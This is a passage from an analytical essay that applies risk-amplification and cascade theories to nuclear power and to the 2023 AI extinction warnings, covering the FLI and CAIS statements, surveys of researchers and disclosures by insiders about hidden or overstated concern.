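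These replies are only partly convincing. Kasperson and colleagues introduced SARF to explain why risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts" cause so much concern, and they define attenuation by a similar comparison, so in practice the expert estimate is the baseline. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the message that enters a station with the one that leaves it, as the chain experiments did. They can then tell whether the message became more alarming without knowing how dangerous the hazard is, but they can't tell whether the public overreacted. Cantor and colleagues had the same problem with opioids, because SARF gave them no way to judge whether society's response was appropriate.

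Critics also argue that SARF can describe a controversy afterwards but cannot predict one. A researcher can attribute alarm to the volume of coverage, or, if heavy coverage causes no alarm, say that other stations attenuated the signal. Because SARF fits both results, it does not explain why one occurred rather than the other. Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that only time would tell whether a theory with predictive power would emerge. By 2022 they accepted that SARF was not a predictive theory, and defended it as a way to organise evidence and suggest hypotheses.

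That is a reasonable defence of a framework, but it weakens any explanation drawn from it. Saying that social amplification caused the alarm after Three Mile Island explains little, because the term covers almost everything people did in response. Researchers could test narrower claims, such as whether disagreement among experts increases concern when the volume of coverage stays the same. Progress on such questions has been slow. According to the 2022 review, nobody studied the four features of information in more depth until Ram and Webler did so, more than 30 years after SARF first appeared.

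### SARF and the cascade model compared

SARF can account for alarm that spreads without imitation, as when the radiation reading at Three Mile Island became more frightening because officials misunderstood it. SARF also covers the consequences of alarm, from the extra shutdowns to the abandoned plant on Long Island, and it explains how censorship, remoteness or the lack of a dramatic event can keep a hazard out of public view. The cascade model explains less of this. In its mathematical version, people observe only each other's choices, so the content of a message cannot change as it spreads.

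The cascade model explains more exactly than SARF why one person's alarm affects another's. It distinguishes people who are persuaded from those who want approval, and SARF has no comparable account of people hiding their doubts. The model also explains how groups with almost the same attitudes can end up with opposite views, and why a consensus might suddenly collapse. Its central claim, that people influenced one another, can be false in a particular case.

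To explain the recovery of support for nuclear power, an investigator using SARF would ask which stations changed their message and how audiences interpreted it. One looking for a cascade would ask whether people had hidden their support until others spoke up. If they had, support might have risen abruptly, but in Gallup's polls it took nine years to rise from 44 to 61 percent. The slow rise is weak evidence against a cascade, because cascades can also develop gradually. Many people separately changing their minds about energy would explain it at least as well.

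## The extinction warnings of 2023 and who spread them

Unlike the alarm after Three Mile Island, the alarm about extinction by AI did not follow an accident. People were mostly reacting to what experts told them, as they had before 2023. In *The Role of Experts in the Public Perception of Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied SARF to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that users associated the risks of AI mostly with existential risk, a term for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, around the time the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. They concluded that experts who took public positions, rather than disasters, had driven this perception. They counted new companies and institutes among the secondary effects.

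Twitter users are not typical of the public, and Neri and Cozman did not trace who had repeated whom. Their study therefore identifies experts as the source of the signal but does not show that a cascade followed. The idea behind the warnings was much older. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the notion of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. What had changed by 2023 was that millions of people could try the technology and far more senior figures were willing to sign their names to warnings.

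### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that soon has millions of users |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issues an open letter calling for a pause in AI development |
| 29 March | TIME publishes an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a complete halt |
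| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 16 May | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) releases its statement on extinction |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeats the warning to the European Parliament |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

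FLI is a non-profit that works on threats to human survival. In its letter, it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and described "an out-of-control race" to build minds that nobody could reliably control. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Elon Musk and other well-known technologists signed, but few people at the leading AI laboratories did. The letter received more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). At the end of May, Popular Science noted in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* that no moratorium had followed.

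Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be prepared to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. Without one, he expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die". When a reporter put those words to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, she laughed. In *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist a few weeks later, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) discussed the incident, wrote that the worry was unfortunately not crazy, and asked why more experts weren't speaking up.

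Hinton was harder to ridicule, because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had not signed the pause letter, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he still worked at Google. His resignation was the sort of event that Kasperson and colleagues expected to alarm people, because it seemed to reveal what insiders really think. But Hinton said that Google had acted very responsibly.

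### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May, CAIS released a one-sentence statement of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gave a sense of scale. Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that a very short text could unite experts who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous but disagreed about the specific risks and remedies. He thought a menu of 30 policies would dilute the message. A short statement is also easier to remember and repeat, and people are more willing to sign it because each extra clause would give someone a reason to refuse.

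Neither Hendrycks's remarks to Roose nor the statement's preamble explains why the sentence refers to "extinction" rather than "existential risk", the specialists' usual term. Existential risk is broader, since it also covers outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent loss of control over their own future. "Extinction" needs no definition, which would suit a text for the public, and it also made for a stark headline.

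The statement was plainly worded, but not everyone who signed it meant the same thing. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He explained that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons. He thought AI belonged in the same category, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". Readers who saw only his name on the list could have misunderstood his beliefs.

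The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The group wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher might believe that many colleagues are worried but keep quiet because she doesn't know whether they would admit it, and a public list of names removes that doubt.

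Kuran and Sunstein describe almost the same process when they explain how a false consensus can suddenly collapse. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his career and that researchers had feared for their jobs if they raised it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. If Krueger and Hendrycks are right, the statement ended an unavailability cascade as much as it started an availability cascade. Both men were campaigning for the cause, so their word is not enough to establish how common such concealment was, but Hinton's silence before he left Google is at least one clear case.

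### Campaigners and their funders

CAIS and FLI fit the description of availability entrepreneurs, a term that implies nothing about their honesty. In *Statement on AI extinction*, the online forum post announcing the statement, the organisers said they hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window, the range of views people consider acceptable to express in public. Hendrycks told Australia's public broadcaster that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". In the broadcaster's report, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent credits CAIS with convincing major industry figures to declare their concerns openly.

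The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The statement then reached the big laboratories, where employees began to sign. CAIS published only the names of signatories above a certain level of standing, because it thought this would give the list more authority. Its press release quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and compared the warning to the early discussions of atomic energy.

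The list of signatories remained useful after the news coverage ended. One signatory commented in the forum discussion that he almost always showed a slide with the sentence and some of the names when he spoke to officials, business leaders or charities. His audiences saw the claim and the names together, and if they then relied on the names to judge the claim, that would be the start of an informational cascade.

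Both organisations depended on rich donors who already worried about AI. Musk had given FLI $10 million for research in 2015, and CAIS had received about $5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. One reader of the forum announcement wanted the list to disclose which signatories had accepted such money. That would have been reasonable, since researchers are less independent when their salaries depend on concern about extinction. But the money mainly explains how the groups could afford to campaign, not why Hinton, who gave up a job to speak, or Schneier, who was not campaigning on extinction, agreed to sign.

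### Scientists, company heads and the allegation of self-interest

Senior scientists lent the warning credibility but added little information about the danger, so a reader who wanted to assess the risk had only the signatories' reputations to go on. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI. Roose also reported that Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

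The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the statement. Most people would find a manufacturer's warning about his own product more persuasive than a competitor's, because he seems to be testifying against his own interests. The executives' warnings were not always so strong. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told senators that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He asked for regulation, including licences for the makers of the largest models. He and two colleagues also proposed an international body similar to the one that monitors nuclear energy. Neither his proposals nor the statement he signed included the call for a pause, which would have affected his own company most.

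Critics suspected that the testimony was not against the companies' interests. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied to the statement on the day it appeared. They argued that the rules industry leaders wanted would further entrench those leaders' power, and that we should be wary of trusting people as firefighters when they profit from spreading fire. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* alleges that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from the harm AI already does. It compares this to Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, a theoretical transport system, which it says he used to undermine plans for high-speed trains in California. Musk signed the pause letter in the same year that he launched his own AI company, xAI.

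Lazar and colleagues also posed a dilemma. If the executives believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres immediately. If they thought the danger was further off, it was less urgent than existing harms or nuclear war. The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because an executive can sincerely fear the technology and still build it if he expects his rivals to do so anyway. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies did not want to destroy the world but could not trust one another to stop. This would explain their conduct but not necessarily excuse it. The second half is a fair objection to the word "priority", although a distant problem can still be urgent if it takes a long time to solve.

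Hendrycks answered the charge of distraction by saying that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weapons were important risks too, and that societies could manage several risks at once. Self-interest could also explain only some of the signatures, because most of the academics who signed owned no AI company and some had been making the same argument long before 2023. The executives could be right despite their interests, but their signatures should count as weaker evidence than those of disinterested experts with the same knowledge.

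### Journalists and officials

Some news organisations made the statement more alarming when they reported it. Schneier, who was surprised by the extent of the coverage, quoted the BBC's headline, "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn." CAIS had asked for the risk to be a priority alongside two others, a comparison the headline left out. Vincent wrote that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison", an example of what Kasperson and colleagues called dramatisation. By contrast, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble, including its remark that people were discussing a broad range of AI risks, and Roose included the views of sceptics who thought the technology too immature to pose an existential threat.

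CNN made the opposite complaint in its media newsletter, saying that news organisations had treated the statement as just another headline and that some major ones had not even put it on their home pages. It compared the coverage to that of the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when reporters covered the virus without conveying how serious it was. CNN and Schneier could both have been right, since a story can appear almost everywhere for a day without dominating the news. Neither counted the articles. But if a cascade had taken hold in newsrooms, we would not expect one of the largest to complain that its competitors were underplaying the story.

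Officials responded quickly. Downing Street had already mentioned "existential threats" on 24 May, after Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When CAIS released its statement, Sunak wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence*, a newsletter that welcomed the statement, reported that this time nobody laughed when a reporter asked about extinction at the White House. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

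Von der Leyen's speech in September is the clearest case of an official repeating the campaigners' own words. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, describe it as an echo of the CAIS warning. AlgorithmWatch notes that a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document listed AI's risks without mentioning societal collapse. That is a large change in two years, although the technology had also changed a great deal.

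Officials attenuated the signal as well as amplifying it. In a speech in late October, Sunak quoted the CAIS sentence and told people not to lose sleep over the risk. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration that referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not mention extinction. Diplomats needed wording that governments with very different views could accept, much as Hendrycks had needed wording for his experts, but they chose a vaguer word rather than a starker one.

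Some people worked at more than one amplification station. Krueger, who initiated the statement, then spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, according to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Officials who consulted the institute and read the statement might have thought they had two independent sources. Krueger left in early 2024 and has since dismissed many of the methods for managing such risks as "silly", so he is unlikely to have controlled what the institute did.

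### Why people signed the pause letter

The only direct evidence about signatories' motives comes from a student project. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter. They chose the first hundred whose addresses were public and added nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. Thirty-seven people, about a quarter, contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, and it has not been peer reviewed. People with time to talk to students may also differ from other signatories.

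Almost none of the contributors signed hoping that the laboratories would pause for six months, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and his fellow computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. The contributors signed anyway because they wanted developers to slow down, regulators to act or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

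Their own worries were mostly about things already happening or that seemed close. Several feared that AI would flood politics with misinformation, help criminals commit fraud or encourage people to become attached to chatbots. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about weapons. Others mentioned lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Nearly all of them were uneasy about how fast companies were releasing systems that nobody fully understood. Only a few, such as the software specialist James Koppel, worried most about extinction.

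This is a mild and unusual form of knowledge falsification. Kuran and Sunstein's typical conformist overstates his fear to avoid disapproval, but these signatories endorsed a stronger claim than they believed because they expected it to do some good. As in the typical case, an outsider who counted the professors among the signatories would have overestimated how many of them feared for humanity's survival. We can't assume that the CAIS statement exaggerated agreement to the same degree. Its only claim was about extinction, so someone who rejected that claim had less reason to sign, though Schneier did.

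### Applying the cascade criteria

A cascade requires people with little private information, so the signatories were an unlikely group to form one. Many had built the systems in question, and those at the laboratories could see results before anyone else. But their knowledge was about the technology as it stood. When Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, asked the Microsoft researcher Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own, Bubeck answered, "We have no idea". An expert who knows how a model is trained has a better basis for judging extinction risk than a politician does, but cannot measure it, and so may reasonably be influenced by what Hinton thinks. Officials and the general public had far less information of their own.

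People did sign in sequence. Hinton and a few others signed the CAIS statement before it went to the laboratories, and most of the 50,000 signatures on the pause letter came after it was public. Prominent names also attracted others. Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that, given the main signatories, he knew the letter could have an impact. The names convinced him that signing could be useful, but they did not persuade him that the letter was right. FLI had also approached hundreds of researchers privately before publication, so they could not have been following a public crowd.

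The order of signing is ambiguous for another reason. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released within four months of each other, and thousands of specialists could try them and become worried independently. Hinton explained his change of mind by referring to the technology's progress, not to his colleagues' opinions. To separate the two influences, someone would need to have surveyed researchers after they had used GPT-4 but before they saw either text. If concern then rose more among those who later saw the list of names than among those who didn't, imitation would be the likelier explanation.

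If Hendrycks and Krueger are right, some researchers hid their fear of extinction before May 2023, which supports the idea that they had kept quiet to protect their reputations. Some signatories then appeared more afraid of extinction than they were. That could be evidence of a reputational cascade only if people had signed to win approval. Nobody in the interview study gave that reason, though few people would admit to it. Anonymous surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to their private beliefs than either list of signatories.

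Dissent did not become rarer, which is the strongest evidence against a general cascade. LeCun continued to mock the warnings in public. A week after the CAIS statement, Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, responded with *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, in which he expressed respect for scientists who had signed but disagreed with them. Lazar and colleagues published their objections within hours of the statement, and Schneier publicly disavowed what his signature implied within two days. People could voice fear of extinction more safely than before, but scoffing at it had not become noticeably more dangerous. Local cascades might still have occurred inside particular laboratories or campaign groups, where outsiders could not easily see who had stopped objecting.

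The fragility of the consensus is hard to judge from 2023 alone. No visible wave of retractions followed Schneier's, though one might have if many signatories had been waiting for somebody to go first. But he was not central to the campaign, and a public reversal by Hinton would have been a much better test. Officials put less emphasis on extinction from 2024, though nobody had discovered that the risk was small. A fragile consensus would fade in this way, but a change of government or of economic priorities could have had the same result.

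### Scientists, officials and the public

Among scientists, the episode looks less like a cascade than a coordinated disclosure, in which people who already had some concern discovered that they could express it together. Many had relevant knowledge, they were responding to the same striking products, and their opponents stayed loud, though some probably did sign because Hinton or Bengio had. More than 350 people had signed the CAIS statement by the day of its release, and because they were not all copying one source, the list is much stronger evidence than a single opinion. It is still weaker evidence than 350 separate findings that extinction was a serious possibility, because the signatories had discussed the question with one another for years and at least one of them did not believe it.

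The case for a cascade is stronger among officials. They could not assess the claim themselves, they took it up within months of one another, and von der Leyen borrowed the campaigners' wording. They also risked more damage to their reputations by dismissing a real danger than by organising a summit about one that never materialised. However, several leaders had heard the warning directly from the people building the technology, and a government without its own expertise ought to consult them. The most likely explanation is a modest informational cascade with some reputational pressure, but proving it would require officials' private papers or recollections.

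There is little sign of a cascade about extinction among the general public in 2023. Concern was already widespread before CAIS published its statement, as the press release itself cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatened humanity's future. Nor did extinction become most people's main worry about AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite American research from 2023 in which people worried more about concrete matters such as losing their jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter, the CAIS statement and Bletchley. They are advocates who want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, but the finding is awkward for their own side, which had put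 great effort into warning about extinction.

Lazar and colleagues said the risk of extinction "went mainstream" in 2023. Their examples were leading publications, Downing Street and a White House document, which all come from officials and the people who write for them. More than three years later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still presented the subject's arrival in mainstream conversation as news.

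## What AI researchers say in public and what they believe

Krueger and Hendrycks claimed that AI researchers had hidden their fear of extinction before the May 2023 statement. Several people in the student interviews about the pause letter, by contrast, had signed a text more alarming than their own views. Both would be knowledge falsification, but the first would lead the public to underestimate researchers' alarm and the second to overestimate it.

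The hidden-worry hypothesis is that before 2023, researchers who feared extinction kept quiet because colleagues would have ridiculed them. The hidden-doubt hypothesis is that since 2023, researchers who think the danger is remote have kept quiet because speaking up would make them seem careless. Both could be true, since they concern different periods and perhaps different people.

| | Hidden worry before 2023 | Hidden doubt after 2023 |
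|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous surveys** | Considerable worry well before 2023, with no great jump afterwards | Less worry than in named statements, and no rise to match the public alarm |
| **Signed statements** | Few signatures until signing feels safe, then many at once | Many signatures from people who privately doubt the text |
| **Private talk** | More frightened than public remarks | Calmer than public remarks |

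Since the release of GPT-4 could also have prompted a rush of signatures, anonymous surveys are more useful, especially those from before 2023.

### What researchers say anonymously

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In the first, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Müller and Bostrom wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that some people were concerned about such machines, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

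The 2016 figure shows that some worry existed long before it was fashionable, but not that researchers were suppressing a strong conviction. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and only 29 percent thought it was probably right. Someone who saw a 5 percent chance of disaster might have said nothing simply because other subjects interested her more.

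In October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers about extinction more directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those contacted. In one question, they were asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

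The team repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 percent, but the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. The doubling exaggerates how much researchers' views had changed, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest change in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10 percent.

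The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 percent, although the broader question included this danger along with others, so the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as the availability heuristic would predict. Respondents' forecasts about technology were even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098.

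None of these questions measures belief in extinction alone, since a respondent might expect people to survive but permanently lose control of their future. A respondent may also give such an outcome a low probability and worry little about it day to day. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

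### Who answers the surveys

About nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Grace defends her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by noting that the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions on extinction. Only about 10 percent of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent.

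This is good evidence that committed safety campaigners did not produce the median, but weaker evidence about the effect of people who recognised the organisers and refused to take part. Grace knows of a few such people, and a very small informal poll suggested they might make up a tenth of non-respondents. She thinks even that many would have had only a small effect on the results.

In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered a question on extinction or disempowerment, or about 760 people, put the chance at 10 percent or more. Even in the worst case for response bias, where everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk negligible, those 760 published researchers would outnumber the first-day signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement by more than two to one. But the 760 would be only about 4 percent of those invited, so the survey alone cannot prove that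 concern is typical.

The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which the team drew its names. These researchers' views matter most for judging whether people in the field hide what they believe, since they have the most inside knowledge and the most to lose by speaking out.

The surveys are modest evidence against widespread hidden doubt. If the alarm of 2023 had mainly led sceptics to hide their opinions, anonymous estimates should have stayed the same, because anonymity protects respondents from disapproval. Instead, the estimates rose slightly. Respondents could still have come to believe the warnings because respected colleagues did, and anonymity would not remove that influence.

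IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts assembled by researchers at MIT. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks from AI, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, which could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Because the ratings were anonymous, fear of looking careless probably doesn't explain the high numbers. The experts could still have been persuaded by one another's arguments, including mistaken ones.

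### Why the experts disagree

Experts can disagree in public while all saying what they believe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why some regard catastrophe as nearly certain and others as practically impossible. He found that they broadly held one of two outlooks, seeing AI either as a tool that people could control or as an agent that people might not be able to control. Many had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from preserving themselves and acquiring resources. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned.

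Field suggests that unfamiliarity influences how people assess the risk. The influence may also run the other way, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and people who find the arguments weak are likely to stop reading. Grace's finding that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else seems to conflict with Field's result, but the two measured different things. A person can think often about the social effects of AI without learning the vocabulary of safety research. Either way, an expert who dismisses the danger because he has not studied it is still saying what he believes.

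Experts who work in different places may also disagree sincerely. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Academics may know less about the latest systems, or company researchers may have a stronger motive to believe their employers' forecasts. Krueger had initiated the extinction statement, and sceptics might have softened their doubts when talking to his team, so the interviews were not a neutral test of private opinion.

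### Accounts of private conversations

The clearest testimony about concealment after 2023 describes hidden worry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". The passage quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* names none of them. If he is right, people at the companies express less concern in public than in private, the opposite of what the hidden-doubt hypothesis predicts. Executives also face a different pressure from the ridicule that Krueger described. A researcher who talks about extinction may look foolish, whereas an executive who does so may alarm investors or invite regulation.

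The journalist Jasmine Sun has heard similar fears in off-the-record interviews in Silicon Valley. Qureshi reports that some of the researchers Sun studies think their technology might kill everyone but are building it anyway. Sun also describes a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans did. She doubts that many people in the laboratories share this view, but anyone who does would have an obvious reason to hide it. Neither hypothesis covers a researcher who expects AI to displace humanity and does not mind.

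Other insiders now state their fears on the record. Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI, has published interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, a figure he called absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. The interviews don't show how common such fears are inside the companies. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff are overrepresented.

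Some other named researchers give estimates far higher than 10 percent. A note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from current and former company researchers: more than 10 percent within a decade, about 50 percent with no timeframe, and 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The median in the anonymous survey was 10 percent, and Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives its lower quartile as 1 percent. The greater worry among the named researchers could reflect hidden doubt, but it could also arise because a researcher who thinks the chance is 1 percent has little reason to announce it and journalists have little reason to ask.

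There is much less direct testimony of hidden doubt about AI risk. The nearest example is Moshe Vardi, who signed the pause letter, but he spoke openly about disagreeing with its text, and he did not sign out of fear of seeming careless. Eminent researchers can publicly dismiss the risk of extinction and keep their standing, as LeCun and Ng have. A junior researcher on a safety team would probably find that harder and be less likely to give an interview about her doubts.

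### Departures and contracts at OpenAI

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike announced they were leaving the company. They had jointly led its team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. An outsider could not tell whether the two men disagreed or Sutskever was just being more polite.

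Contracts made such statements even harder to interpret. A few days after the two announcements, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about the threat to the shares and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

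A former employee who stays silent because breaking her contract would cost her her savings has not falsified her beliefs, though the public may wrongly take her silence for satisfaction. Someone bound by the terms could still say that AI might kill everyone, but not that OpenAI was handling the danger badly. Because the terms prohibited criticism of the company but not praise, they could only have made insiders look more content than they were. Leike's remark shows that at least one prominent person criticised the company anyway.

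On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the dangers of AI included a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risk, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

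Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is fairly direct evidence that some employees felt unable to voice their concerns openly, a year after the extinction statement had supposedly ended the taboo. They may have feared for their jobs more than for their reputations. Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, so the pressure either varied between workplaces or affected people differently.

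### Other reasons why public and private views differ

A researcher who dismissed the risk in 2020 and warned about it in 2023 may have changed his mind. Grace's surveys can't show whether an individual did, because they report changes across whole samples and the people who answer vary from year to year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey with a better design, which questioned both a new sample and people who had answered the 2016 survey. The new sample's forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2060, close to the 2016 respondents' forecast of 2058, but those questioned twice had moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076. Comparing only the separate samples would have suggested that opinion was stable. The same method would work for tracking changes in beliefs about extinction risk.

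Small polls taken after a wave of publicity are weak evidence of whether researchers' views have changed. In early October 2026 the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In Grace's 2024 survey, 34 percent favoured slower progress and 34 percent favoured faster progress. With only 103 people in the later poll, the difference could be due to chance, and the two polls used different questions.

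Selection can also make a group look frightened even when everyone in it states their views accurately. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience almost the same question Grace had used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent before the event, about three times the mean among AI researchers. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to attend such an event, just as they are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. Samuel Marks of Anthropic says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that more senior employees are generally more concerned. They may know more, but companies founded by people worried about AI may also have recruited and promoted people who shared that worry.

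### How to detect hidden views

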